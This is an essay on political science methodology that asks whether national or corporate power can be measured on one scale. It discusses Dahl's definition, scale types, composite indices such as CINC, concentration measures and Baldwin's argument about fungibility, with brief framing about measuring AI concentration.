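# Whether power can be measured on a single scale, and what follows for measures of AI concentration

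## What measuring power on one scale would require

Scholars of politics have never agreed on how to measure power. Economists can add up the value of a person's house, savings and car because each has a price in money. Scholars who study relations between states have long argued over whether soldiers, factories, alliances and scientific talent can also be measured in a common unit. If they can, an analyst could work out how much power a state has in total, and whether it has more than it had ten years ago.

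The argument matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people often say that AI is concentrating power in a few companies, or in one or two countries. This implies that some quantity has risen, but the evidence is usually a proxy, something people can count in place of something they cannot. Examples are a share of the world's computing power, a share of a market, and a lead in test scores. Nobody can judge a proxy without some idea of what it stands for, so a definition of power has to come first.

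### Power over others

Much of the literature starts from a definition that the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave in *The Concept of Power* (1957). Actor A has power over actor B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. An actor can be a person, an office, a company or a government. In Dahl's example, a police officer has power over drivers if he directs them to turn left when most of them would have gone straight on. A bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they were already doing so.

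For Dahl the bare statement that A has power over B is not very informative. A fuller one names the *base* of the power, meaning the power resources that A can draw on. A US president facing the Senate has the veto, jobs to hand out and some popularity with voters. It also names the *means*, which is what A does with the base, such as threatening the veto. The *scope* is the set of matters on which A can change what happens, and the *domain* is the set of people or actors whose behaviour A can change. (Dahl called these people "respondents" and used "domain" as another word for the base, which can confuse anyone who goes back to the original.)

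That leaves the amount, which Dahl defined as a difference between two probabilities:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts, and *p*₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not. Suppose the Senate would vote for a tax increase with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and with probability 0.1 without one. Then *M* is 0.3. If a teacher politely suggests a holiday book to a student and the chance of the student reading it stays at 1 in 100, *M* is zero. If the teacher threatens to fail the student and the chance rises to 99 in 100, *M* is 0.98. *M* is negative when A's action makes B less likely to do it, as when a son reliably goes swimming if his parent asks him to mow the lawn.

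*M* looks like a candidate for the single scale because it has a natural zero and ranks any two actors who seek the same response from the same people. Comparison is harder when the scope or the domain differs. Dahl could almost certainly get each of ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near the office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought it arbitrary to say which had more power unless one is ready to treat the two relationships as comparable, because there is "no valid way" of combining scope, number of people and change in probability into one scale. Counting the people affected doesn't help either, because influencing 49 undergraduates on a question of federal policy is different from influencing 49 senators.

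Dahl and two colleagues used votes from 1946 to 1954 to rank 34 US senators by how much the Senate's chance of passing a measure changed with each senator's position. They made one ranking for foreign policy and another for tax and economic policy. Three senators were in the top group on both, but six in the top group on tax were in the bottom group on foreign policy, and several others ranked high on foreign policy and low on tax. Anyone who wanted a single overall ranking would have had to decide how much weight to give each policy area.

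The study's proxy was also a problem. Nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before each vote, so the researchers used the votes themselves. A senator who influenced no one but correctly guessed how the majority would vote would have ranked highest. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon.

### Why power is hard to observe

Power is a capacity, so an actor can have it without using it, just as a strong person is strong while asleep. Observers therefore tend to look at something related to power that they can see. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) draws on the political theorist Peter Morriss to describe two mistakes this leads to.

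The *exercise fallacy* equates power with its successful exercise. The United States did not achieve its goals in Vietnam, yet few people would call it the less powerful side in the 1960s. Success can also come without power. Lukes and Haglund (2005) give an example in *Power and Luck*, in their account of the political theorist Brian Barry's views. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will more often see the outcomes it wants, but this makes it luckier, not more powerful. The chameleon senator is another example of success without power.

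A measure of power has to give some weight to outcomes, even though a single defeat is weak evidence of who is powerful. Some scholars explained the American defeat in Vietnam by saying that the United States had the power but lacked the will to use it. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, objects that this kind of explanation can fit any outcome, so it can't be used to test who is powerful.

The *vehicle fallacy* equates power with the resources that produce it. A bottle of whisky can make somebody drunk, but only if somebody drinks it, and how drunk depends on the drinker. In Kitchen's account, soldiers and money likewise have the potential to produce power, but what they produce depends on the dealings in which someone uses them.

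Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, disputes that this is a fallacy, arguing that analysts may reduce power to resources if they measure the resources relationally. The power of a sum of money, for instance, depends on how much everyone else has. This seems right but incomplete. It is somewhat reassuring for people who track AI, since most of their figures are counts of resources, and it means that a share is usually more informative than a raw total. But even a share of all the money doesn't show whether the people one is dealing with want to be paid.

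Counts can also mislead when the method of estimation changes. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians rebased the country's gross domestic product (GDP), updating the picture of the economy behind their estimates, and the figure rose by 89%. As Kitchen points out, no serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, though several published formulas for national power would give that result.

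### What rankings, gaps and shares each need

Even if someone overcame these difficulties and gave every actor a number, the conclusions we could draw would depend on the type of scale used. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) provides the standard classification, and the three types that matter for power are ordinal, interval and ratio scales.

An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale, the usual example, numbers minerals from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. The step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, and one could square all the numbers without losing any information. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero is a convention. Celsius is an interval scale, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. A ratio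 scale, such as length or mass, has a true zero, and one can change only the size of its unit, as in converting inches to centimetres.

Common claims about power need different scales:

| Claim | Weakest scale that supports it | Changes to the numbers that leave the claim intact |
|---|---|---|
| A is more powerful than B | Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order |
| A's lead over B has doubled | Interval | A new unit, a new zero |
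| A has twice B's power | Ratio | A new unit only |
| A holds 40% of all power | Ratio, with a meaningful total | A new unit only |

Claims about concentration belong in the bottom row because they are claims about shares. If three actors score 10, 20 and 30 on a scale whose zero is a convention, the leader seems to hold half of the total. Moving the zero so that the scores become 110, 120 and 130 preserves their order and the gaps between them, but the leader's share falls to 36%. A trend in concentration computed from such scores would therefore depend partly on where someone put the zero.

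The total in the bottom row is a separate requirement. Density has a ratio scale, but the sum of two stones' densities is not a useful number. Holdings of money or computer chips can be added, but it is less clear that power can, since two allies together may achieve far more or far less than the sum of what each could achieve alone.

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that it has become a guide for designing statistical software despite long-standing criticisms, and Stevens himself conceded that "illegal" averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. Given these objections, only a modest version of the point about concentration holds. If a claim changes when only the zero of the scale moves, it partly reflects the choice of zero and not just the world.

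### The exchange rate between resources

Most proposals for measuring power begin with several resources and combine them. The result is a composite index, one number that someone makes by weighting and adding several indicators. A small example shows what the weights do. Actors A, B and C hold all of two resources, X and Y, in these percentages:

| | X | Y | Composite, equal weights | Composite, Y counted double |
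|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 33.3 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 35 | 36.7 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| Concentration (HHI) | 4,600 | 3,600 | 3,450 | 3,356 |

With equal weights, A leads B by 40 to 35. If Y counts double, B leads A by 36.7 to 33.3, although nobody's holdings have changed. The lead changes hands when Y counts one and a half times as much as X, so the choice of weights determines who leads.

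Weights set an exchange rate between the things being combined. Weighting X and Y equally assumes that one percentage point of the world's X is worth one percentage point of its Y, which is as substantive as any other assumption about their relative worth. The rate between units then depends on how much of each exists. If the world holds 1,000 units of X and 100 units of Y, equal weights make one unit of Y worth ten of X. If the total amount of X doubles and everyone's share stays the same, one unit of Y becomes worth twenty of X, although no analyst chose that rate or had any reason to think it correct.

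Ranking by dominance avoids weights by placing one actor above another only if it is at least as high on every component and higher on one. Dahl considered a similar test for scope, in which one actor's scope is larger than another's only if it includes every response in the other's and at least one more. In the example, B ranks above C because it has more of X and as much of Y, but A can't be ranked against either. This is a serious limitation, since most people would want to compare A with B. The method also works over time. If an actor's share has risen on some components and fallen on none, the actor has gained under any choice of positive weights.

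The bottom row of the table gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration that competition authorities use. One squares each holder's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

For X this is 60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600. Squaring gives large holders more weight than their share alone would. According to *Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's merger guidance, a single firm with the whole market produces 10,000, five equal firms produce 2,000, and a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

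The equal-weight composite has an HHI of 3,450, lower than that of X or Y alone, because A is ahead on X and behind on Y, and averaging evens the actors out. The lowest possible HHI with three holders is 3,333, which occurs when their shares are equal. Power therefore looks almost evenly spread on the composite, even though A holds 60% of X.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what X and Y are for. If B can use its Y to obtain whatever A gets from X, the composite is fairly accurate. But if X does something that Y cannot do or buy, the composite greatly understates A's power in that area.

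### Where the weights could come from

Kitchen holds that existing measures of national power choose and weight their variables in an essentially arbitrary way, because there is no common standard for comparing different kinds of resources. Lukes and Haglund offer a reason to doubt that better data would fix this. Having more power overall means being able to bring about more *significant* outcomes, and the natural way to judge significance is by the effect on people's interests, which requires a value judgement. If one company can set the wages of a million people and another can decide which news those people read, two analysts could agree on every fact about both companies and still disagree about which is more powerful.

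Conjoint measurement is, in principle, a way to discover an exchange rate instead of choosing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with the example of a gas, whose volume depends on both temperature and pressure. If we observe how volumes compare as both vary, and the comparisons follow certain regular patterns, we can build scales for temperature and pressure from their joint effect.

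For power, the joint effect would be Dahl's *M*. An analyst would observe how far B's behaviour shifts as A's holdings of X and Y vary, find combinations that produce the same shift, and work out how much Y makes up for a lost unit of X. This requires many comparable trials with the same B and the same issue, and more X must increase the shift whatever the level of Y. A legislature that votes hundreds of times a year might come close to supplying such data, though the chameleon shows that even those data can easily mislead. Great powers seldom repeat the same dispute. A rate estimated from tariff disputes would apply to that scope and domain, and might not hold for wars.

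### Two meanings of "realist"

The word "realist" has two meanings in this debate. In international relations, realists explain world politics largely by the distribution of power among states. In the philosophy of measurement, a realist about a quantity believes that it exists independently of measurement, as a rod has a certain length whether or not anyone measures it. The opposing view, conventionalism, is that applying the quantity depends partly on people's choices about how to measure it.

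Someone can hold either belief without the other. A realist in international relations could accept that measures of power are rough conventions among diplomats and still find them good enough for theory. A critic of that school could think that, for every A, B and issue, *M* is a plain fact about what B would do, but deny that these facts add up to a total.

Guzzini sets out three main positions on whether power can be added up into a total. Realists in international relations need a common denominator for power because balance-of-power theory requires comparing how much power states have, and they point out that diplomats have repeatedly found one. Relational critics answer that no such unit exists, because a resource's worth depends on who uses it, on whom and over what, and few resources have much fungibility (the degree to which a resource useful for one purpose can be used or exchanged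 for another). Constructivists regard any accepted measure as a social convention that lasts as long as people agree on it and can change how the states it ranks behave.

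## The realist case for an overall measure of national power

Realists in international relations argue that because no world government protects states from one another, each state has to look after its own safety by watching its rivals, building up its forces and finding allies. Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state becomes much stronger than the rest, the others will try to match it, alone or together.

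Anyone who wants to apply the theory has to know which state is strongest overall. Knowing that one has the larger navy and another the larger army isn't enough, because a war might draw on both, along with the factories and recruits behind them. Applying power-transition theory, the main rival account, requires the same overall comparison. Its supporters expect war when a rising state draws level with the leading one, whereas balance-of-power theorists expect rough equality to keep the peace. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, tests both predictions on data from 1816 to 2014, using one overall power score per state. It finds that stronger states start more confrontations, which favours balance-of-power theory, but also that very unequal pairs of states fight less often than equal pairs, which favours power-transition theory.

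Realists also describe periods by their number of "poles", the states in the top rank. The Cold War had two, the United States and the Soviet Union. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, thought two poles were safer than several because each would watch the other closely and depend less on allies. Counting poles requires only a ranking and a clear drop in power below the top group. To compare two alliances, however, an analyst has to add up the power of their members, which requires a ratio scale with a meaningful total.

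### Combined capabilities

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued for ranking states by their combined capabilities. States use economic means for military ends and military means for economic ends, so he saw no sense in weighing each capability separately. A state's rank depended on its population and territory, natural resources, economy, military strength, and political stability and competence. Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist, had listed nine components of national power, including national morale and the quality of diplomacy.

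Waltz gave no formula for combining his components of power. He compared counting the great powers to counting the major firms in an industry with only a few, and thought common sense was enough for both. Critics objected that power has no common unit. Waltz answered in 1990 that this was a practical problem in applying the theory, not a problem for theory building (Guzzini 1993, *Structural power*).

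He had a point, since a theory can refer to something that nobody yet measures well. Common sense was also good enough in 1950, when no other state was nearly as powerful as the United States or the Soviet Union. But it is little help when two states are about equally powerful or lead in different areas, which is when people most want a measure.

John Mearsheimer narrowed the list in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He defines power as what a state has, not the outcomes it gets. He distinguishes *latent power*, the wealth and population from which a state can build armed forces, from *military power*, the forces it has built, chiefly its army and the air and naval forces that support it. A state can have more latent power than a rival but less military power, because some states turn more of their wealth into weapons than others and do it more efficiently. In the Second World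 War the Soviet Union built more weapons than Germany from a smaller industrial base.

This reduces the weighting problem, since wealth and population count only for the forces they could produce. It also ties the measure to great-power war, especially on land. A state's rank on Mearsheimer's scale may be a poor predictor of whether it gets its way over trade rules or technology.

Hedley Bull conceded more to the sceptics in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He accepted that nobody can quantify overall power precisely, but thought that we cannot do without the concept and that states' relative positions become apparent when they bargain. His account is persuasive as a description of how diplomats think, but it risks being circular as an explanation of who wins. If bargaining is the only evidence of overall power, overall power can't also explain how the bargaining turns out. A measure that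 doesn't depend on outcomes would avoid this problem, and researchers have built several from things they can count.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the best-known of these measures in 1972. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) belongs to the Correlates of War Project, which collects data on states and their wars since 1816. It has six indicators:

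| Dimension | Indicator | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Spending | In current pounds until 1913, then current US dollars |
| Military | Personnel | Regular forces on 1 January, without reserves |
| Industrial | Iron and steel production | By weight |
| Industrial | Energy consumption | In coal equivalents |
| Demographic | Total population | |
| Demographic | Urban population | Cities above 100,000 people until 2001, above 300,000 from 2002 |

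The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) explains the calculation in three steps. For each year, one first adds up each indicator over all states to get six world totals. One then divides each state's figure by the total, so a state with 300,000 of the world's 20 million soldiers has a share of 0.015. Finally one averages the state's six shares:

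CINC = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅ + *s*₆) / 6

A state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 scores 0.031, the average of the six. A state with a 100% share of all six would score 1. Where a figure is missing, the project averages the available shares. About 83% of the yearly scores use all six shares. Because the others use fewer, the scores for a given year may not add up to exactly 1.

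The compilers define power as the ability to exercise and resist influence, and say that it is not identical to material capabilities. They admit to assuming that equal amounts of an indicator contribute equally to capability whichever state holds them, so every soldier counts the same regardless of training and equipment. They chose indicators that had roughly the same meaning in 1816 as today, which rules out almost anything invented since. They aimed to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of capability, not to make the best predictor of success in diplomacy or war.

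Just one of the six indicators can greatly affect a country's overall score. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* lists past corrections to the data, including one to a typing error that gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about one million. This correction cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

### China and the United States on the index

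China is well ahead of the United States on CINC. In 2007 it scored 0.199, against 0.142 for the United States and 0.073 for India in third place. Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026) dates the newest version of the data to February 2026. That version runs to 2022, and one can infer from a few figures that China must still lead.

Steel production alone is enough to put China ahead of the United States on the index. Coogan (2023) gives World Steel Association figures for 2022 in which China made 53.9% of the world's steel and the United States 4.3%, less than India or Japan. Steel is a sixth of the index, so this gap of 49.6 percentage points puts China about 8.3 points ahead. The United States leads only on military spending. Its share is roughly two fifths of the world total, so even if China spent nothing, the United States would gain back less than 7 points. China also has more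 people, more city dwellers and more soldiers, and it uses more energy.

CINC's equal weights imply some odd equivalences. One percent of the world's steel output in 2022 was about 19 million tonnes, and one percent of the world's population was about 80 million people. Producing 19 million tonnes of steel therefore adds as much to a state's score as having 80 million people, nearly the population of Germany, not counting the extra score for those who live in cities.

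Few observers in 2007 would have called China the stronger country. The political scientist Phil Arena, as summarised on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that CINC gives too much weight to raw materials and doesn't adjust for the quality of armed forces. Mearsheimer had already dropped steel for the years from 1960 on, measuring latent power by gross national product instead of the equal mix of steel and energy he used for earlier years. This seems right, but it gives up the long, uniform series that the Correlates of War Project chose steel to provide.

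### How concentrated power is among states

Singer's group wanted to know whether the spread of capabilities among the major powers affects how often they go to war. Researchers pursued the question for almost four decades, according to *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Ray and Bentley 2010). Answering it requires one number for the whole group of states as well as one for each state.

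In 1973 Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, went through the existing measures of inequality and found several unsuitable. One difficulty is that the major powers are few. The Gini index, which economists use for income, can't exceed 1 − 1/*N* in a group of *N* members under the usual formula for small groups. If one member holds everything, the Gini is 0.5 in a group of two and 0.9 in a group of ten. Ray and Singer's own index always runs from 0 to 1:

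CON = √[ (Σ*s*ᵢ² − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*) ]

Here *s*ᵢ is each major power's share of the total held by all the major powers, as a fraction, and *N* is the number of major powers. The sum of squared shares, Σ*s*ᵢ², is the HHI divided by 10,000. It ranges from 1/*N*, when all shares are equal, to 1, when one state has everything. The formula subtracts the minimum from this sum, divides by the range, and takes the square root. For a fixed number of states, the formula therefore ranks distributions in the same order as the HHI. Taagepera and Ray (1977), in *A Generalized Index of Concentration*, later showed that the formula belongs to a wider family of indices, along with one that uses entropy, and gave formulas for converting between these and about a dozen others.

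The three actors from the previous section can serve as an example. Their shares of resource X were 60%, 30% and 10%, so the squared shares add up to 0.46:

CON = √[ (0.46 − 0.333) / 0.667 ] ≈ 0.44

The index is 0.20 for Y, which has shares of 20%, 40% and 40%, but only 0.13 for the equal-weight composite of X and Y. Singer's group used the six CINC indicators, so their results also depend on CINC's weights.

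The rescaling also removes information about the number of powers. International Futures, a forecasting model at the University of Denver, uses the index as a more systematic alternative to judging by eye whether a system is bipolar or multipolar. But the index is 0 for both two equal powers and five equal powers, while the plain HHI would be 5,000 for two and 2,000 for five.

The result also depends on which states count as major powers. Suppose two states each hold about half of the total and three others hold almost nothing. The index is about 0.61 with all five on the list and 0 with the three weak ones removed. An analyst therefore has to decide which states are major powers before calculating the index, but that is much of what anyone counting poles wants to find out.

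### Subtracting what a country uses up

CINC and GDP are gross measures. They count what a country has or makes without deducting what it needs to keep going. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that this exaggerates the power of countries with large populations. A billion people produce a great deal, but most of that output goes to feeding them, caring for the sick and old, and policing them. A state can use only the remainder, its *net* resources, against others. Nineteenth-century China had a far larger population than Britain but lost both Opium Wars to it.

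Nobody keeps full accounts of a country's assets and liabilities, so Beckley uses a proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. GDP represents the size of the economy, and GDP per head represents how efficiently it runs and how much it has left over.

The choice of measure makes a large difference to the comparison between the United States and China. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, puts China's economy 15% above America's at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in China. China has about 4.2 times as many people, so its GDP per head is 1.15 / 4.2, or about 27% of the American figure. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head therefore gives China 1.15 × 0.27, or about 31% of the American total. China's economy would need to be about twice the size of America's to equal it on this measure.

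Beckley's formula has no visible weights, but it does contain a choice, since GDP per head could count for more or less than it does. One can raise it to a power *w*, where *w* = 1 is Beckley's formula and *w* = 0 is plain GDP:

| *w* | China's score as a percentage of America's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 115 |
| 0.11 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 60 |
| 1 | 31 |

The American lead is fairly robust here, because the United States comes out ahead if GDP per head has more than about a ninth of the weight of GDP. The size of the lead is much less certain. The claim that the United States has three times China's power assumes that *w* is 1, and the argument about net resources does not show this. The table also assumes that GDP should be compared at purchasing power parity. Fortune (2026) reports that the United States still had the larger economy at market exchange rates in March 2026, so it led on both GDP and GDP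 per head and would come out ahead for any *w* above zero.

Subtracting costs more literally can give a different answer. *The Balance of Power and War* describes a measure by Anders, Fariss and Markowitz that deducts from GDP only what it takes to keep the population alive. If that costs $1,000 per person a year, the deduction is about $1.4 trillion for China and $0.3 trillion for the United States. China's GDP at purchasing power parity is larger by about $3 trillion or more, so China stays ahead after the deduction. Beckley's proxy in effect deducts far more than subsistence. That may well be right, since governments can't spend everything above subsistence on foreign policy, but how much they can spend is a political question.

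The proxy also gives odd results when borders change. A country with 10 people and a GDP of 100 has a GDP per person of 10, so it scores 100 × 10 = 1,000. If it absorbs a poor neighbour with another 10 people and a GDP of 10, its score falls to 110 × 5.5 = 605. A conquest can be a burden, but a loss of two fifths seems excessive when the new territory covers some of its own costs. This is one reason to use the measure to rank states and not to calculate their shares of world power.

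Other multidimensional measures fall between CINC and Beckley's. Moyer, Meisel and Matthews built one in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (2022) and projected it under 29 scenarios, in which China most often passes the United States in the early 2040s. China was already ahead on CINC in 2007.

### When one state leads on everything

William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States was the first leading state in modern history to be far ahead in every component of power, whether economic, military, technological or geopolitical. It would therefore rank first however those components were weighted. Nineteenth-century Britain had the strongest navy and for a time the most advanced industry, but continental rivals had much larger armies. The Soviet Union matched the United States in military strength with a far smaller economy. In those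 periods, one had to decide how much each component counted before saying which state was first.

Wohlforth ranked states by dominance, which places one state above another if it leads on every component. This needs no weights, and the logic is sound as far as it goes. It also gives some information about the size of the lead. If A is ahead of B by 30 percentage points on one component and by 5 on another, its lead on any weighted average is between 5 and 30 points. A unipolar world requires a large gap between the first state and the second, so the smallest lead must be large for the world to count as unipolar under any choice of weights.

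The argument depends on which components are on the list. In 1999 China had about four times as many people as the United States and more soldiers, so the United States did not lead on all six of CINC's indicators. Wohlforth could reasonably answer that people and soldiers matter only through the wealth they produce and the battles they can win, which is roughly Beckley's view. But leaving a component off the list gives it a weight of zero, so the argument still needs some judgement about weights, though a much rougher one than a formula needs.

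It also stops working once a rival leads on any component that people agree is important. The Belfer Center credits China with a third of the world's manufacturing output by value, against less than a fifth for the United States. Anyone who calls the United States stronger now has to say how much manufacturing counts.

Guzzini's reply to Wohlforth would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of components. He argues that the value of each component depends on the relationship in which a state uses it. Akgül and Renda (2020), in *Reconsidering Power in International Relations*, quote his view that an analyst must know the values and beliefs specific to that relationship to attribute power. A nuclear arsenal may deter an enemy but be useless for persuading an ally to cut its farm subsidies.

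But the dominance argument still holds when only the weights vary. Suppose only soldiers matter in one dispute and only money matters in another. A state with more soldiers and more money than its rival has the advantage in both. The weights can change with every relationship, as long as none is negative and a resource is worth the same whoever holds it.

Guzzini's reply undermines those two conditions. North Vietnam was fighting at home for something it cared about much more than the United States did, so a soldier or a dollar did not give each side the same amount of influence. A resource can also reduce its owner's influence. A very large army makes a state's threats more believable but may make its promises of restraint less believable, which is a disadvantage when the state wants a nervous neighbour to disarm.

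The Correlates of War Project had the same difficulty with geography. It accepts that location affects what a state can do, since an island is harder to invade and a landlocked country has more neighbours to fear. It left location out of CINC because location concerns the relationship between two states, not the characteristics of one, and so gives no valid comparison across all states. A relational critic would say that most of what makes resources useful also depends on the relationship between two states.

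Wohlforth could still say that in 1999 the United States had more resources than any other state, whomever it was dealing with. That may be sufficient for a theory about which states are strong enough to challenge the leader. But we can't infer from it whether the United States could get a particular government to change a particular policy, which is what "power over" means.

Akgül and Renda try to close this gap with more data. They accept much of Guzzini's argument but think values and beliefs are hard to measure, so they propose adding two countable variables, a state's diplomatic representation abroad and its record of past wars, to the material ones. Both reflect dealings with other states, but a total across all of a state's relationships is weak evidence about any one of them. A government with 150 embassies may still have no power over the government it is negotiating with.

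## The relational objection that power has no common currency

The idea that a state's power can be added up draws heavily on a comparison with money. J. David Singer, who later helped create CINC, wrote in 1963 that power is to political scientists what money is to economists, the medium through which they observe and measure transactions. G. E. G. Catlin had argued in 1927 that politics could not become a science until it had a unit of value. The political scientist David Baldwin quoted both in *Money and Power* (1971), examined the comparison in detail, and concluded that politics has no common currency.

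Baldwin holds the relational view that power exists only between particular actors and over particular matters. If he is right, an actor's power has no total, so better data will not produce one.

### Power as a currency

The sociologist Talcott Parsons and the political scientist Karl Deutsch developed the comparison most fully, in the 1960s. Parsons thought that power circulates much as money does, and that officials who have it can do their jobs more effectively. Deutsch thought that citizens give a government their support in exchange for decisions it can enforce, and that power is the currency that makes the exchange easier. On this view, an actor could hold a stock of power, as people hold money, and an analyst could try to count it.

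Baldwin thought they should have compared power with *purchasing power* rather than money. Purchasing power is a relationship in which A gets B to sell something, while money is a resource, like an army. *Power and Social Exchange* (1978) gives the example of a customer who wants a loaf of bread and could pull a gun, beg, offer a million dollars or pay the price on the tag. Each is an attempt to get the shopkeeper to do something he would not otherwise do, but only the last two use money. Robinson Crusoe had no purchasing power until Friday arrived, because there was nobody to buy from.

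Purchasing power also has a scope and a domain. Most people cannot buy nerve gas or certain kinds of friendship, and an American quarter is useless in a French vending machine. Economists can usually ignore these limits because money buys most things from most people, but political scientists cannot, because the resources they study are useful for fewer purposes and with fewer people.

### What money does

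Economists usually define money by what it does. It is a unit of account for stating what things are worth, a medium of exchange that people accept because they can pass it on, and a store of value that they can keep for later.

Baldwin considered money's role as a unit of account fundamental. He imagined an economy with 500,000 goods and services but no money, where each would have a price in terms of each of the other 499,999, making about 125 billion exchange rates in all. Once people agree to price everything in one good, such as gold or rice, 499,999 prices are enough. Only then can a medium of exchange work well, because people who accept something to trade later need to know roughly what it will buy.

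Deutsch admitted that nobody can count power exactly, but thought one could estimate it from the soldiers, voters or supporters available. Baldwin replied that before money existed, people could have estimated purchasing power in the same way, from pigs and grain. Money removed the need for such estimates. So if power is like money except that it has no standard measure, it is like purchasing power in an economy without money.

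Soldiers are as easy to count as pigs, but people have not agreed to express the value of all other power resources in terms of one. Baldwin did not think this lack of agreement was a permanent feature of power. He suggested that prehistoric people may have agreed on physical strength as the measure of political power before they agreed on any measure of wealth.

Symbols of legitimate authority, such as votes, titles and uniforms, are the nearest thing politics has to a medium of exchange. A sheriff's badge lets its wearer give orders that people will obey, but only for a few purposes. A sheriff can stop a car but can't set a tax rate. In a totalitarian state, membership of the ruling party may work for nearly every purpose, and Baldwin suspected that constitutional government depends partly on keeping symbols of authority from becoming so versatile. If so, the low fungibility of power is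 partly deliberate, and people could undo it.

Political resources are also unreliable stores of value. Baldwin pointed out in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that oil and uranium were not power resources before the nineteenth century, because nobody had a use for them. Nuclear weapons help a state deter an attack, but they become a liability when it wants one of its citizens elected UN Secretary-General. Inflation can reduce what a dollar buys, but it doesn't make the dollar a liability to the person holding it.

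### The argument against an overall measure

The French sociologist Raymond Aron had made a similar objection in *Peace and War* (1962). As Guzzini explains, economists can treat a person's many wants as one quantity to maximise because money already puts those wants on a common scale. Governments also want many things, such as security, prestige and influence over their neighbours, but they have no such scale for trading them off.

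Put together, Aron's and Baldwin's objections amount to the following argument:

1. To total an actor's power across issues, an analyst needs a rate of exchange between the resources that matter for one issue and those that matter for another.
2. Such a rate could come from high fungibility, because owners would then swap resources freely and the swaps would set the rate. It could also come from a single dominant issue, because each resource would then count for as much as it contributed to that issue.
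3. Power resources are not highly fungible.
4. No single issue dominates world politics.
5. So there is no such rate, and nobody can form a total except by choosing weights.

Baldwin called the idea of one overall international power structure, unrelated to any particular issue, "virtually meaningless". Guzzini (2009) quotes this judgment with approval in *On the measure of power and the power of measure*.

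The case against premise 4 is that war is the final test of power, so everything else should be measured by how much it improves a state's chance of winning. Parsons and Deutsch held a similar view, saying that force backs power as gold backs paper money. Baldwin answered that most economists regard the gold theory of money as wrong. Gold, like anything else, is worth what people will give for it, and the usefulness of force also depends on people's attitudes, which differ between societies and over time. Kitchen adds that nuclear-armed states have had serious disputes without using significant military force against each other, which makes it doubtful that military strength ranks above every other resource.

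I think premise 4 is right about world politics in general but too strong for some periods. A government that expects an invasion next year has good reason to value factories by the tanks they can build, so Mearsheimer's measure makes sense in that case.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and Baldwin supported it mostly with examples. The owner of an oil field can easily sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack can't readily use that ability to become a leader of the Third World. Similarly, a candidate who threatened voters with nuclear attack would lose a mayoral election in New Haven. These examples are convincing but extreme, so they don't show how fungible a typical resource is. Baldwin accepted that some resources are more fungible than others. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats to rank high, and hula hoops to rank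 low. He proposed low fungibility as the best working assumption for the next decade of research.

### Waltz's answer to Aron

Aron gave several reasons for thinking that international politics could not have a theory like those in economics, including the lack of a unit of measure. Waltz (1990), in *Realist Thought and Neorealist Theory*, agreed that no unit comparable to the dollar applies to all political means and ends, but denied that a theory needs one. Adam Smith's theory contains hardly any numbers and depends on none of them, and economists can state that supply equals demand without counting anything.

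Waltz's reply is a good answer to the claim that a theory must contain numbers, but it doesn't really meet Aron's objection. Smith did not need to know the price of bread, but the bakers and customers he wrote about did. His theory describes what people do when they can compare prices, and diplomats have none to compare. Guzzini (2009) calls Waltz's reply insufficient because the difference between money and power lies in how people deal with each other, so a theorist can't remove it by defining terms more carefully.

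Even if Waltz was right about theory, his answer offers little help to people who want to measure concentration. By his own account, measurement matters when someone applies a theory to the world. Anyone who claims that power is more concentrated than it was five years ago is applying a theory in this way, and must identify a quantity that has risen.

### Art's defence of force

The political scientist Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, argued that military power is useful well beyond war. It can have *spillover* effects, as when countries that feel safe under an ally's protection open their markets to one another. A government can also use *linkage*, deliberately tying a military matter to another issue, for example by offering protection only in return for better terms of trade. Force can matter in both ways without being as fungible as money.

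Baldwin responded in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art replied in the same issue with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). Their positions were closer than the exchange might suggest. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, Baldwin accepted that force is fungible but held that how fungible it is depends heavily on the context.

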